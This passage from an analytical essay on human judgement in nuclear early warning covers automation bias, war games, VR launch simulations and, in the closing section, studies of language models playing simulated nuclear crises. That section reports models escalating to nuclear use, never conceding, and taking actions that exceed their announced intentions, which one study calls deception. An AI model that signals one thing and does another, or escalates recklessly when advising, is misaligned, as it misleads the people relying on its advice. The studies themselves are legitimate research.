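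The evidence about the school in Minab, Iran, is harder to interpret. Agahi writes that an American strike on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children. Keating writes that the probable cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, on a day when American forces struck 1,000 targets. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarising CNN, says that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the building as a school.

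If these accounts are right, people failed to check, but not necessarily because they trusted AI too much. Old data could mislead officers who used no AI, and the warning they reportedly ignored came before the strike. General Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

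Poor checking can also be a commander's choice. Keating cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that helped select targets and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably mistaken, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Training operators to be more sceptical would not change that level.

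### Showing uncertainty

One remedy is for the machine to show how likely it is to be right, so that people know when to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a simulator, using a computer aid that indicated where ice was forming on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was on average, while others saw its confidence rating change during the flight. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working.

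This helps only if the confidence is justified. The cadets at West Point changed their answers 1.8 times as often for an adviser labelled "thoroughly tested", and Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Responding to such a label would be sensible in real life, but the result also shows that a false one can easily mislead a trained person. A program's confidence that a nuclear war has begun would act as a similar label, and nobody would have been able to check whether it was justified.

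Explaining a machine's answer can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or takes too much effort to follow. Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that the best designs push people to verify the answer for themselves.

### Recording one's own judgement first

People can also write down their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people think before they saw the advice, for instance by having them choose first, reduced reliance on bad advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked these designs least.

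Everyone in the aircraft test had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the civilians still followed about 18 per cent of its wrong suggestions. The test had no comparison group that saw the suggestion first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped. Answering first may also lead people to defend their own answer when the machine is right.

A crew with three minutes could not easily do everything twice, but one officer could look at the sensor data without seeing the software's assessment while another used the assessment, and the two could then compare their conclusions. The separation is essential, since Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two people who shared the same computer aid made no fewer mistakes than one person alone.

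### Inserting test errors

If people stop looking because they never find anything, a supervisor can add test targets. Airport software already does this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they missed one. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards. This is only indirect evidence for a warning centre, because searching a bag is different from questioning a computer's conclusion.

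Test errors would also let a military measure how well its crews check. If a crew caught 45 of 50 test errors, its true detection rate would probably be between 78 and 97 per cent. That would be far better evidence than the record of real false alarms, which contains only a few serious cases. The result would still apply only to the kinds of error that the testers had thought to insert.

Using false data to test whether crews check their machines is dangerous in nuclear warning, since simulated attack data on live screens caused the alarm of November 1979. The test data would have to stay on one crew's displays and be removed before anyone outside could act on it. Crews who knew about the tests might also mistake a real attack for a test. Inserting errors into the daily sorting of tracks, where a mistake does little harm, would be safer than staging a false mass attack.

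### Training on failures

Most training shows people how a system behaves when it is working correctly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. The people who checked least were also the ones who followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment is much better evidence that seeing mistakes in training changed how people checked than that it prevented wrong decisions.

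This training is probably the easiest remedy, and it uses none of the three minutes. It depends on showing trainees convincing failures. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are real examples, but in 1980 the numbers on the screens jumped about in a way that looked wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that today's AI often fails by producing plausible but false output. The report about the Chinese ship would make a better exercise, because it looked like any other intelligence report.

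## Exercises, war games and virtual reality as substitutes for experience

Trainers can show crews real examples of computer errors, but they have to invent a nuclear attack because they have no real one to show. Warning crews practise on simulated launches, commanders hold exercises, and officials play war games. Since 2020 a few people have also played the US president during a simulated attack in virtual reality.

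### What crews and commanders practise

Missile warning crews train on copies of their consoles. An instructor feeds in simulated sensor data for an event, such as a launch from a known missile field, and the crew has to identify it, work through a checklist and report in time. This trains technical judgement well because engineers can work out what a launch would look like and the instructor can tell the crew at once whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition therefore hold fairly well.

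Crews expect an attack during an attack drill, and the drill teaches them to report it quickly. On real shifts, where every alarm is false, they learn to look for a fault instead. They therefore get little practice at telling a real attack from a false alarm.

Drills also tend to reward correct procedure. The Air Force used to give its missile launch officers monthly tests with a pass mark of 90 per cent. In 2014 it found that dozens of officers at a base in Montana had been cheating, partly because their superiors expected them to score 100. A test on which nearly everyone gets full marks can't show who has good judgement.

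Command exercises bring the command posts together. STRATCOM holds a large one, Global Thunder, most years. These exercises can reveal practical faults. Blair reported, for example, that key advisers had joined the conference call too late.

The president rarely takes part in these exercises, and someone else usually plays the role. Jimmy Carter reportedly joined some drills. In 1982 Ronald Reagan watched part of an exercise called Ivy League, in which William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president. In 2020 Defence Secretary Mark Esper played himself in an exercise about a limited Russian nuclear strike in Europe. The government publishes no list, so there may have been other cases, but few are publicly known from more than sixty years of nuclear command.

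James Anderson, a senior Pentagon official until 2020, argued for simulations in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (Anderson, 2022), citing China's new missile fields and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But presidents have reasons to avoid them, because practice takes time for a decision they will probably never face, and a leak of their choices could embarrass them or help an enemy.

### War games with senior officials

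A war game usually gives players more time and freedom than a command exercise. During the Cold War, senior American officials played many games that included a possible nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games to study why players decided against nuclear attacks. They did so partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

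The results of the games match history on this point. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that in practice the answer to Pauly's question has been "an almost unqualified no". But the reasons the officials gave are mostly reasons not to start a nuclear war. Those reasons would restrain a president much less if hundreds of missiles already seemed to be on their way, because the enemy would appear to have started the war.

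Proud Prophet was a secret Pentagon war game held in June 1983. About 200 people played for nearly two weeks, using real war plans. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken's 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*, the American side in the game tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side stop, but the Soviet side hit back harder, and the war grew until about half a billion people had died.

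Bracken credits the game with turning officials against the idea of a limited nuclear war. If so, it was useful because it showed them how their plans might fail. It is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done, since Americans played them, and much of the official report is still secret. It was also only one game, and other players with the same plans might have stopped after the first exchange.

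### The same crisis, 115 times

Organisers rarely repeated older games with the same scenario and starting conditions, so they couldn't tell which features had produced the result. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran one game with 115 teams and 580 players, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first half, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second half, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The game took about three hours.

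The researchers randomly assigned teams to have, or not have, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. They also varied whether the enemy had the same weapon to use against the team.

| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first half | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second half |
|---|---|---|
| The team only | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
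| The enemy only | 28% | None |
| Neither side | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first half. In the second half, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about equal in size, that was roughly nine teams. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine would have come from the half of teams that had it is below 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

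Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. Teams that knew the enemy might disable their weapons mostly became more careful, and one player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". But many of these teams responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or a machine. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system.

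That order fits Horowitz's prediction about states that doubt their second-strike capability. It would also be extremely dangerous, because a failed computer chip or a broken link could look like a cyberattack, and the commanders might have no one to check with.

An online game can collect results from many more players. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum used one called SIGNAL to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield warheads, make nuclear use more likely. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* describes SIGNAL's board, where hexagonal tiles form three invented countries coloured purple, green and orange. The designers avoided red and familiar borders so that players would be less likely to think of real countries.

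SIGNAL went online in May 2019. The team recruited players through social media, mailing lists, campus events and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Anonymous players are more likely than generals in a seminar room to lose interest or launch a missile for fun. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey experiment with related scenarios. Comparing the survey with the game can show whether people choose differently after playing through a crisis than after reading about one.

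AI models can now play such crises too, but people get no practice when a model makes the choices. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the alarming headlines that have followed these AI-played games.

### President for fifteen minutes

Schneider's players knew what the enemy had done, so they never had to decide whether to believe a warning. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, built a virtual-reality simulation of that decision. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that holds the president's identification codes.

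In the exercise described in IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant takes the oath of office as president and soon learns that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. The participant has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Nobody can say whether the warning is an error. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles mentions seven minutes to decide. The 15-minute figure may cover the whole crisis, since Blair's timeline also leaves the president seven minutes after the briefing. The exercise uses the deadline that launch on warning creates.

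Weiner and Kütt gathered their data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. A seminar announcement from the program describes the work as an experiment and two controlled observations. The researchers wanted to know which options people considered valid, and what information and advice affected them. They interviewed participants afterwards. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) includes transcripts of the interviews and of what people did in the simulation, deposited for release in December 2025.

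Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. In The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt says that most people picked an option that escalated the war and very few did not respond. The two accounts don't quite match, because the third who did not launch in Riles's account are more than "very few". They may describe different stages of the research or different versions of the simulation.

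Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and protected military assets before human lives. She and Kütt conclude that a real president might not decide as rationally as American policy assumes. The results support this conclusion, but they don't show that two-thirds of presidents would launch.

One reason for caution about the simulation is that people's choices depend on the options they are given. The psychologist Paul Slovic is working with Weiner and Kütt on a study of how such lists affect nuclear decisions. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose "no launch" when it is listed. When it isn't, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they feel deeply uneasy about it. The simulation is therefore a poor measure of what people want, though it may be a good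 way to study how a badly designed briefing can sway them. If the president's real briefing lists only strikes, the simulation reproduces a fault that the Pentagon could fix.

Other surveys have found similar effects. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 Americans about an invented ground war with Iran. Participants could continue the war and lose up to 40,000 American troops, or use a nuclear weapon. Some read that the weapon would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, others that it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone could choose either strike or continue the war. Scientific American reports that adding the deadlier strike made more people choose the one that would kill 100,000.

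The number of lives saved didn't explain the choices either. Fewer people supported a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that would cut them from 8,000 to none, although each would save 8,000 soldiers. A president could make the same error if an adviser put an enormous strike on the list mainly to make a smaller one look moderate.

### How far to trust the results

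Players know that nobody will die, which could bias a game in either direction. Someone who would never order a real strike may try one in a game to see what happens. Senior officials may hold back more than they would in a war, because their colleagues are watching and will remember who started the nuclear exchange. The officials in Pauly's study worried about reputation, and their own reputations are at risk even in a game.

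Long games can partly overcome this. Thomas Schelling, who organised crisis games for officials, recalled that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real" (quoted by Schneider and colleagues). Three hours of argument is probably closer to a real crisis than a survey question is, though it still can't make players fear for their families.

Repeating a game under different conditions deals with another part of the problem. All of Schneider's teams knew they were playing a game, so this alone can't explain why only some of them used nuclear weapons. Her finding that the cyber weapon made teams bolder is therefore more credible than a forecast based on the 9 per cent figure. But the game's artificiality may have affected some teams more than others, because players who receive a powerful new weapon may think the organisers want them to use it.

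Scenarios also reflect their designers' assumptions. The Nuclear Biscuit received funding from Global Zero, a group that campaigns against launch on warning. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the designers say their aim is "to force people to grapple with the consequences of current U.S. nuclear strategy". The simulation can still be accurate, and its deadline is close to Blair's. A supporter of launch on warning might have built one in which the president waits, loses the silos and then faces a second threat. People would learn more from trying both versions than from trying only one.

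Students may not behave like officials. The West Point cadets did much better than young civilians at identifying aircraft, so training and selection can matter a great deal. Weiner and Kütt recruited both students and professionals, and 56 per cent of Schneider's players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Officials will also take part if asked. Members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried the virtual-reality simulation in January 2022, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

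If experts and novices make similar choices, researchers can rely more on novices, who are cheaper and easier to find. But agreement wouldn't show that either group had chosen well, because neither has experienced a nuclear attack. Professional rank may also matter less than character. In the Iran survey, people who supported harsh punishments such as the death penalty were more willing to use nuclear weapons, so two panels of equally senior officials could give quite different answers.

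I think the most serious problem is the base rate.

 

A game about nuclear war nearly always contains an attack, and players learn to expect one. Suppose that half the alarms in a training course are real, and that trainees learn that a certain pattern of sensor data means an attack nine times out of ten. To find out what the same pattern means on duty, they would have to correct for the difference:

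odds on duty = odds in training × (base-rate odds on duty / base-rate odds in training).

If half the alarms in a training course represent real attacks, a crew that is 90 per cent confident in an alarm is giving odds of 9 to 1 that it is real. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real on duty, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. A crew that kept its 90 per cent confidence from the course would overestimate that probability by a factor of about 100.

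This also affects how to read Weiner and Kütt's result. People who put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis have good reason to think that the attack is real within the scenario, because a false alarm is a less obvious thing to simulate. Some of those who launched may have guessed this correctly without being reckless about war.

### A training course with hidden answers

A better training course would mix simulated attacks, false alarms and ambiguous cases. Trainees would know that they were in an exercise, but neither they nor the instructor in the room would know which type each case was, since an instructor's voice can give it away.

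A hypothetical training course has 100 cases. Twenty are attacks that a careful crew could recognise, and 60 are false alarms whose cause the crew could find, such as a broken sensor or a research rocket. The other 20 are ambiguous. They all present the same kind of evidence, but only five are attacks, so the best possible answer to each is a 25 per cent chance of attack.

Trainees would state the probability of an attack, *p*, and receive a score after each case:

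score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the attack was real and 0 if it wasn't. Low scores are better. This rule, the Brier score, rewards honesty. If a trainee believes that the chance is *q*, the score they can expect from answering *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes it worse.

| How the trainee answers | Average score over the 100 cases |
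|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.75 |
| 0% every time | 0.25 |
| 25% every time | 0.19 |
| Correctly in the clear cases, 0% in the ambiguous ones | 0.05 |
| Correctly in the clear cases, 25% in the ambiguous ones | 0.04 |

Always answering 0 per cent would earn a perfect score on the real record of alarms, but in this course it scores worse than always giving the base rate. The scores should not be used to decide promotions, or the course could end up like the tests in Montana.

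To avoid teaching the wrong base rate for attacks, the course could have trainees first judge how strongly the sensor data point to an attack, then combine that judgement with a political estimate of how likely one is. The instructor would vary the political estimate between sessions to reflect anything from an ordinary day to a severe crisis.

The course should also vary the software's reliability without telling the crew. In the engine-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught far more failures when reliability varied. Instructors could then measure how often a crew caught the software's mistakes and how often it overruled a correct answer. These two rates determine whether human checking helps.

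This is slow when errors are rare. If the software is wrong once in ten cases, a crew needs about 500 cases to meet 50 errors, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the crew needs 2,500 hours. Instructors would have to make the software err more often than the real system does, and a crew that meets frequent errors will be more alert than it would be on a quiet night shift, so its results would show its best performance.

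The final test should be written by a different team from the one that wrote the course. If a crew does well on the course's cases but badly on the test, it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the course.

A president could never work through enough practice cases for a score to be meaningful. With one exercise a year, a four-year term gives four decisions, and someone tossing a coin would get all four right 1 time in 16. A president could still learn which questions to ask and that waiting is allowed. Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" listed on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. An exercise would be a good way to test whether a president under pressure notices them.

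A course like this could teach people to judge a warning system, including how to compare independent sources, recognise a failing machine and say how unsure they are. It could not teach them how a government behaves when it has decided to start a nuclear war, because the people who write the cases don't know. It also could not give them the true base rate, or show how a crew would act if they believed the missiles would kill people they loved.

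### When an exercise looks like an attack

The more realistic an exercise is, the more harm it can do if someone mistakes it for the real thing. Test data caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, and an unannounced drill led to the false alert in Hawaii in 2018. Trainers can prevent many such mistakes by keeping simulated data off live computers and telling crews when they are training, but they have much less control over how a rival interprets an exercise.

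In November 1983, NATO used its annual Able Archer exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an invented war in Europe. That year's version included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared aircraft to carry nuclear bombs, and Perroots advised against a matching American alert.

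People still disagree about how close the Able Archer exercise came to causing a war. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, writing that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". In his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argued that Soviet commanders had understood Able Archer as an exercise.

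A commander can reasonably raise readiness without believing that an attack is likely, so the Soviet alert doesn't prove that Soviet commanders thought one was. Raising readiness does little harm if the warning is false and could save the aircraft if it is true. Under the rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), a chance of a few per cent might be enough to justify it. Strategic Air Command acted on the same reasoning in June 1980, when it had bomber crews start their engines.

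Miles may be right that Moscow did not expect war, but the exercise could still have been dangerous. If the United States had answered the Soviet alert with one of its own, Soviet officers would have had better evidence of an attack than the exercise had given them. Each side could then have reacted to the other's precautions.

Advance notice lowers the risk that a rival will mistake an exercise for preparations for an attack, but a government planning a surprise attack could also announce an exercise. Russia held large announced exercises in Belarus in February 2022, and some of the same forces then invaded Ukraine. Organisers can lower the risk further by avoiding periods of crisis, warning rivals about changes in procedure, and leaving out real weapons and aircraft. A course in a closed room with simulated data needs no real forces, so it would create no military activity for a rival to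 see by satellite and misinterpret.

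## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no experience of nuclear war either, but they have learned from much writing about it. Researchers have recently put them in charge of states in simulated crises. If the models showed good judgement in these simulations, they might help people who lack experience. Even if they didn't, they might be useful opponents for people in training.

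### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a hidden value, such as 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The player whose action had the higher value usually gained territory,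 and a large enough lead won the game.

Actions at the nuclear level, including threats, carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

Nine games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the player with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
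|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | None | 2 of 14, both by accident | 1 of 14, by choice |
| Actions that roughly matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
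| Average error in forecasts, in points on the scale | 85 | 97 | 149 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use. AI Frontiers reported that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure is the share of games, not of decisions. Payne's totals don't all agree, but by one count the models chose an action at or above that level 28 times before the last turn of a game. Even if both players had also done so on every last turn, the total would be about 11 per cent of their 658 choices. Some of the choices at or above that level were threats, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike.

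Nuclear use made an opponent back down only 14 or 18 per cent of the time, depending on which of Payne's figures is right. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The scoring helps to explain this, because a player who conceded would normally lose territory, and deaths did not affect the score. A player could even win by destroying the other side's cities, since the game ended in mutual destruction only if both launched all-out attacks on the same turn. In a real war, the victim's second-strike capability is supposed to prevent such a victory. The models were shown who had gained ground after each turn, though not the scoring values.

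GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another. He accepts that the deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one of those stories, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Running the same story with and without a deadline would better show the deadline's effect.

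### Deception and prediction

Claude mostly did what it had announced when little was at stake, but 70 per cent of its actions worth between 200 and 500 points, a range that includes nuclear threats, went further than it had announced. Payne calls this deception, but his paper is unclear about when opponents saw the announcements. According to one passage, they were a way to communicate within a turn; according to another, opponents saw them only on the next turn. In the second case, a false announcement could not have hidden the move it accompanied, though a run of honest ones could still have misled an opponent about later moves.

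The models' forecasts look accurate on average, and Claude's were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time. That margin is wide, though, because all the conventional actions lie between 0 and 100. A model that forecast limited sanctions would count as accurate even if the opponent launched a ground offensive.

The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast a conventional attack for the nineteenth. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had wrongly expected the earlier pattern to continue, as a warning crew might dismiss a real attack after years of false alarms.

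### A benchmark without right answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The rest concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. The researchers put real countries into the scenarios and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

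| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | None | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Below 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
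| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

These figures cover the escalation scenarios. In the remaining answers, the models chose to threaten or use conventional force.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the level of nuclear use in 9 of its 14 games in Payne's study, but chose nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its answers in the other. This gap is too large to be explained by a game offering more chances to use a nuclear weapon. At 1 in 10,000 per decision, a game of 20 decisions would include nuclear use about once in 500 games. The studies' different rules and stories must account for most of the gap, so neither figure measures a fixed tendency of the model.

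The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. For 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The true share is probably higher, because five runs can easily miss a rare answer. A model with a one in ten chance of choosing a nuclear option would still give non-nuclear answers in all five runs 59 per cent of the time. An officer who asked the model only once could not tell from its answer that it might have answered differently.

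However, consistent answers are not necessarily sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

The country in the scenario affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The added sentences changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because a weaker state may have better reasons to make nuclear threats.

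A model's caution in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model but refused to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. Almost every answer opposed building nuclear weapons. The results on stopping other states from building them need more care because the labels "no intervention" and "high intervention" are swapped in the only such example the paper prints in full, though this may be only a misprint.

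The fixed options also forced some of the models' answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, in 14 of 24 answers on arms control the models chose it and proposed conditional cooperation.

### Are models more aggressive than people?

No people played in Payne's tournament, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. AI Frontiers nevertheless quotes a New York Post headline that called AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", and describes it as accurate. Chris McGuire likewise told ChinaTalk that studies had shown AI to be much more prone to nuclear use than people in war games.

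The best-known comparison with people is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive, which is stronger than the original wording. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models or people would use nuclear weapons more readily.

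In Schneider and colleagues' game, 9 per cent of the 115 human teams used nuclear weapons. Comparing that with Payne's 95 per cent would be misleading, because the scenarios, choices and scoring were all different.

Another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, had language models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some began arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The newer models in Payne's study kept track of their opponents' reputations and had recognisable styles of play, so they seem more capable strategists. It is less clear that they are steadier, since the models in the benchmark often changed their answers. None of these studies gave models from 2024 and 2026 the same test, and companies have since replaced many of the models in the newer studies.

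### From a game to a real system

These studies are more relevant to a chatbot that summarises intelligence or drafts options for a commander than to early warning software. Playing a president is a different task from classifying whether a track is a missile, so the studies don't measure how often warning software would raise a false alarm.

In one of Payne's scenarios, which resembles a false alarm, players were told from the start that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Claude wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could trigger the war it was trying to prevent, and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. But the models had no sensor data to examine, and were told that hesitating would mean annihilation.

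Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect what models recommend. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt made them reason in Japanese. Payne and Jensen's team used only English.

The models may also have recognised the kind of crisis they were in. Payne based his two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and their leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One leader's profile called him unpredictable and described his style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini was repeating this phrase from its instructions when it wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a deliberate tool. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the profiles don't fully explain the models' behaviour.

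Payne suggests that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons may have influenced the models. The models have presumably also learned from novels and film scripts, in which a crisis that ends without escalating makes a poor story. Neither Payne's study nor the benchmark can separate the influence of such writing from a model's ability to reason about a new situation.

### Advice without authority

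Critics think such studies test something no government would do. AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would hand over the launch decision, and argues that leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine's advice they disagree with. It cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that militaries need AI to find small moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance.

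Language models can influence nuclear decisions without making them, although Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let them decide. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that AI could recommend targets to a president or advise that some were no longer worth striking. A program that drafted the list of options could also sway the choice, much as the added strike did in the survey by Slovic and colleagues.

AI Frontiers warns that leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. If a model wrote the first draft of the options, those ideas might be the model's, and the benchmark suggests they would often include nuclear threats. However, neither study tested whether people changed their minds after reading a model's advice, and Jensen and colleagues leave that for future research.

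### Models as practice opponents

Payne sees more promise in using models for simulation, because they can play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people, provided that researchers first check where the models behave like people and where they don't. One way to check would be to have models play Schneider and colleagues' game and compare their rate of nuclear use with the human teams' 9 per cent. A model that used nuclear weapons in half its games would be a poor substitute for those teams, and even a model that matched their rate might not behave like the leaders of Russia or China.

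Some faults in an adviser could be useful in an opponent. If a model plays differently each time, trainees can't memorise its moves. An opponent that is restrained for 18 turns and then attacks would teach them not to rely too much on a reputation for restraint. But an opponent that never concedes would teach them that offering a way out is pointless. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, so instructors would need to include opponents who do the same.

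Models could also help to write scenarios. Experts wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 151 basic cases, and software turned them into thousands of variations, which is a sensible division of labour. If a model wrote the basic cases, it might mostly produce new versions of the Cuban Missile Crisis. People would still have to check each case and decide how many of the alarms should be real.

Payne's accident rule could be the most useful part of his game for training. After the model launched a nuclear strike, trainees could estimate the probability that it was deliberate. The computer would record whether it was, so an instructor could score the estimates immediately with the Brier rule. Trainees would get feedback that real events have never provided on this kind of political judgement. They would also become used to one program's behaviour and an invented accident rate, so the instructor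 should keep changing both and sometimes have a person play the opponent.
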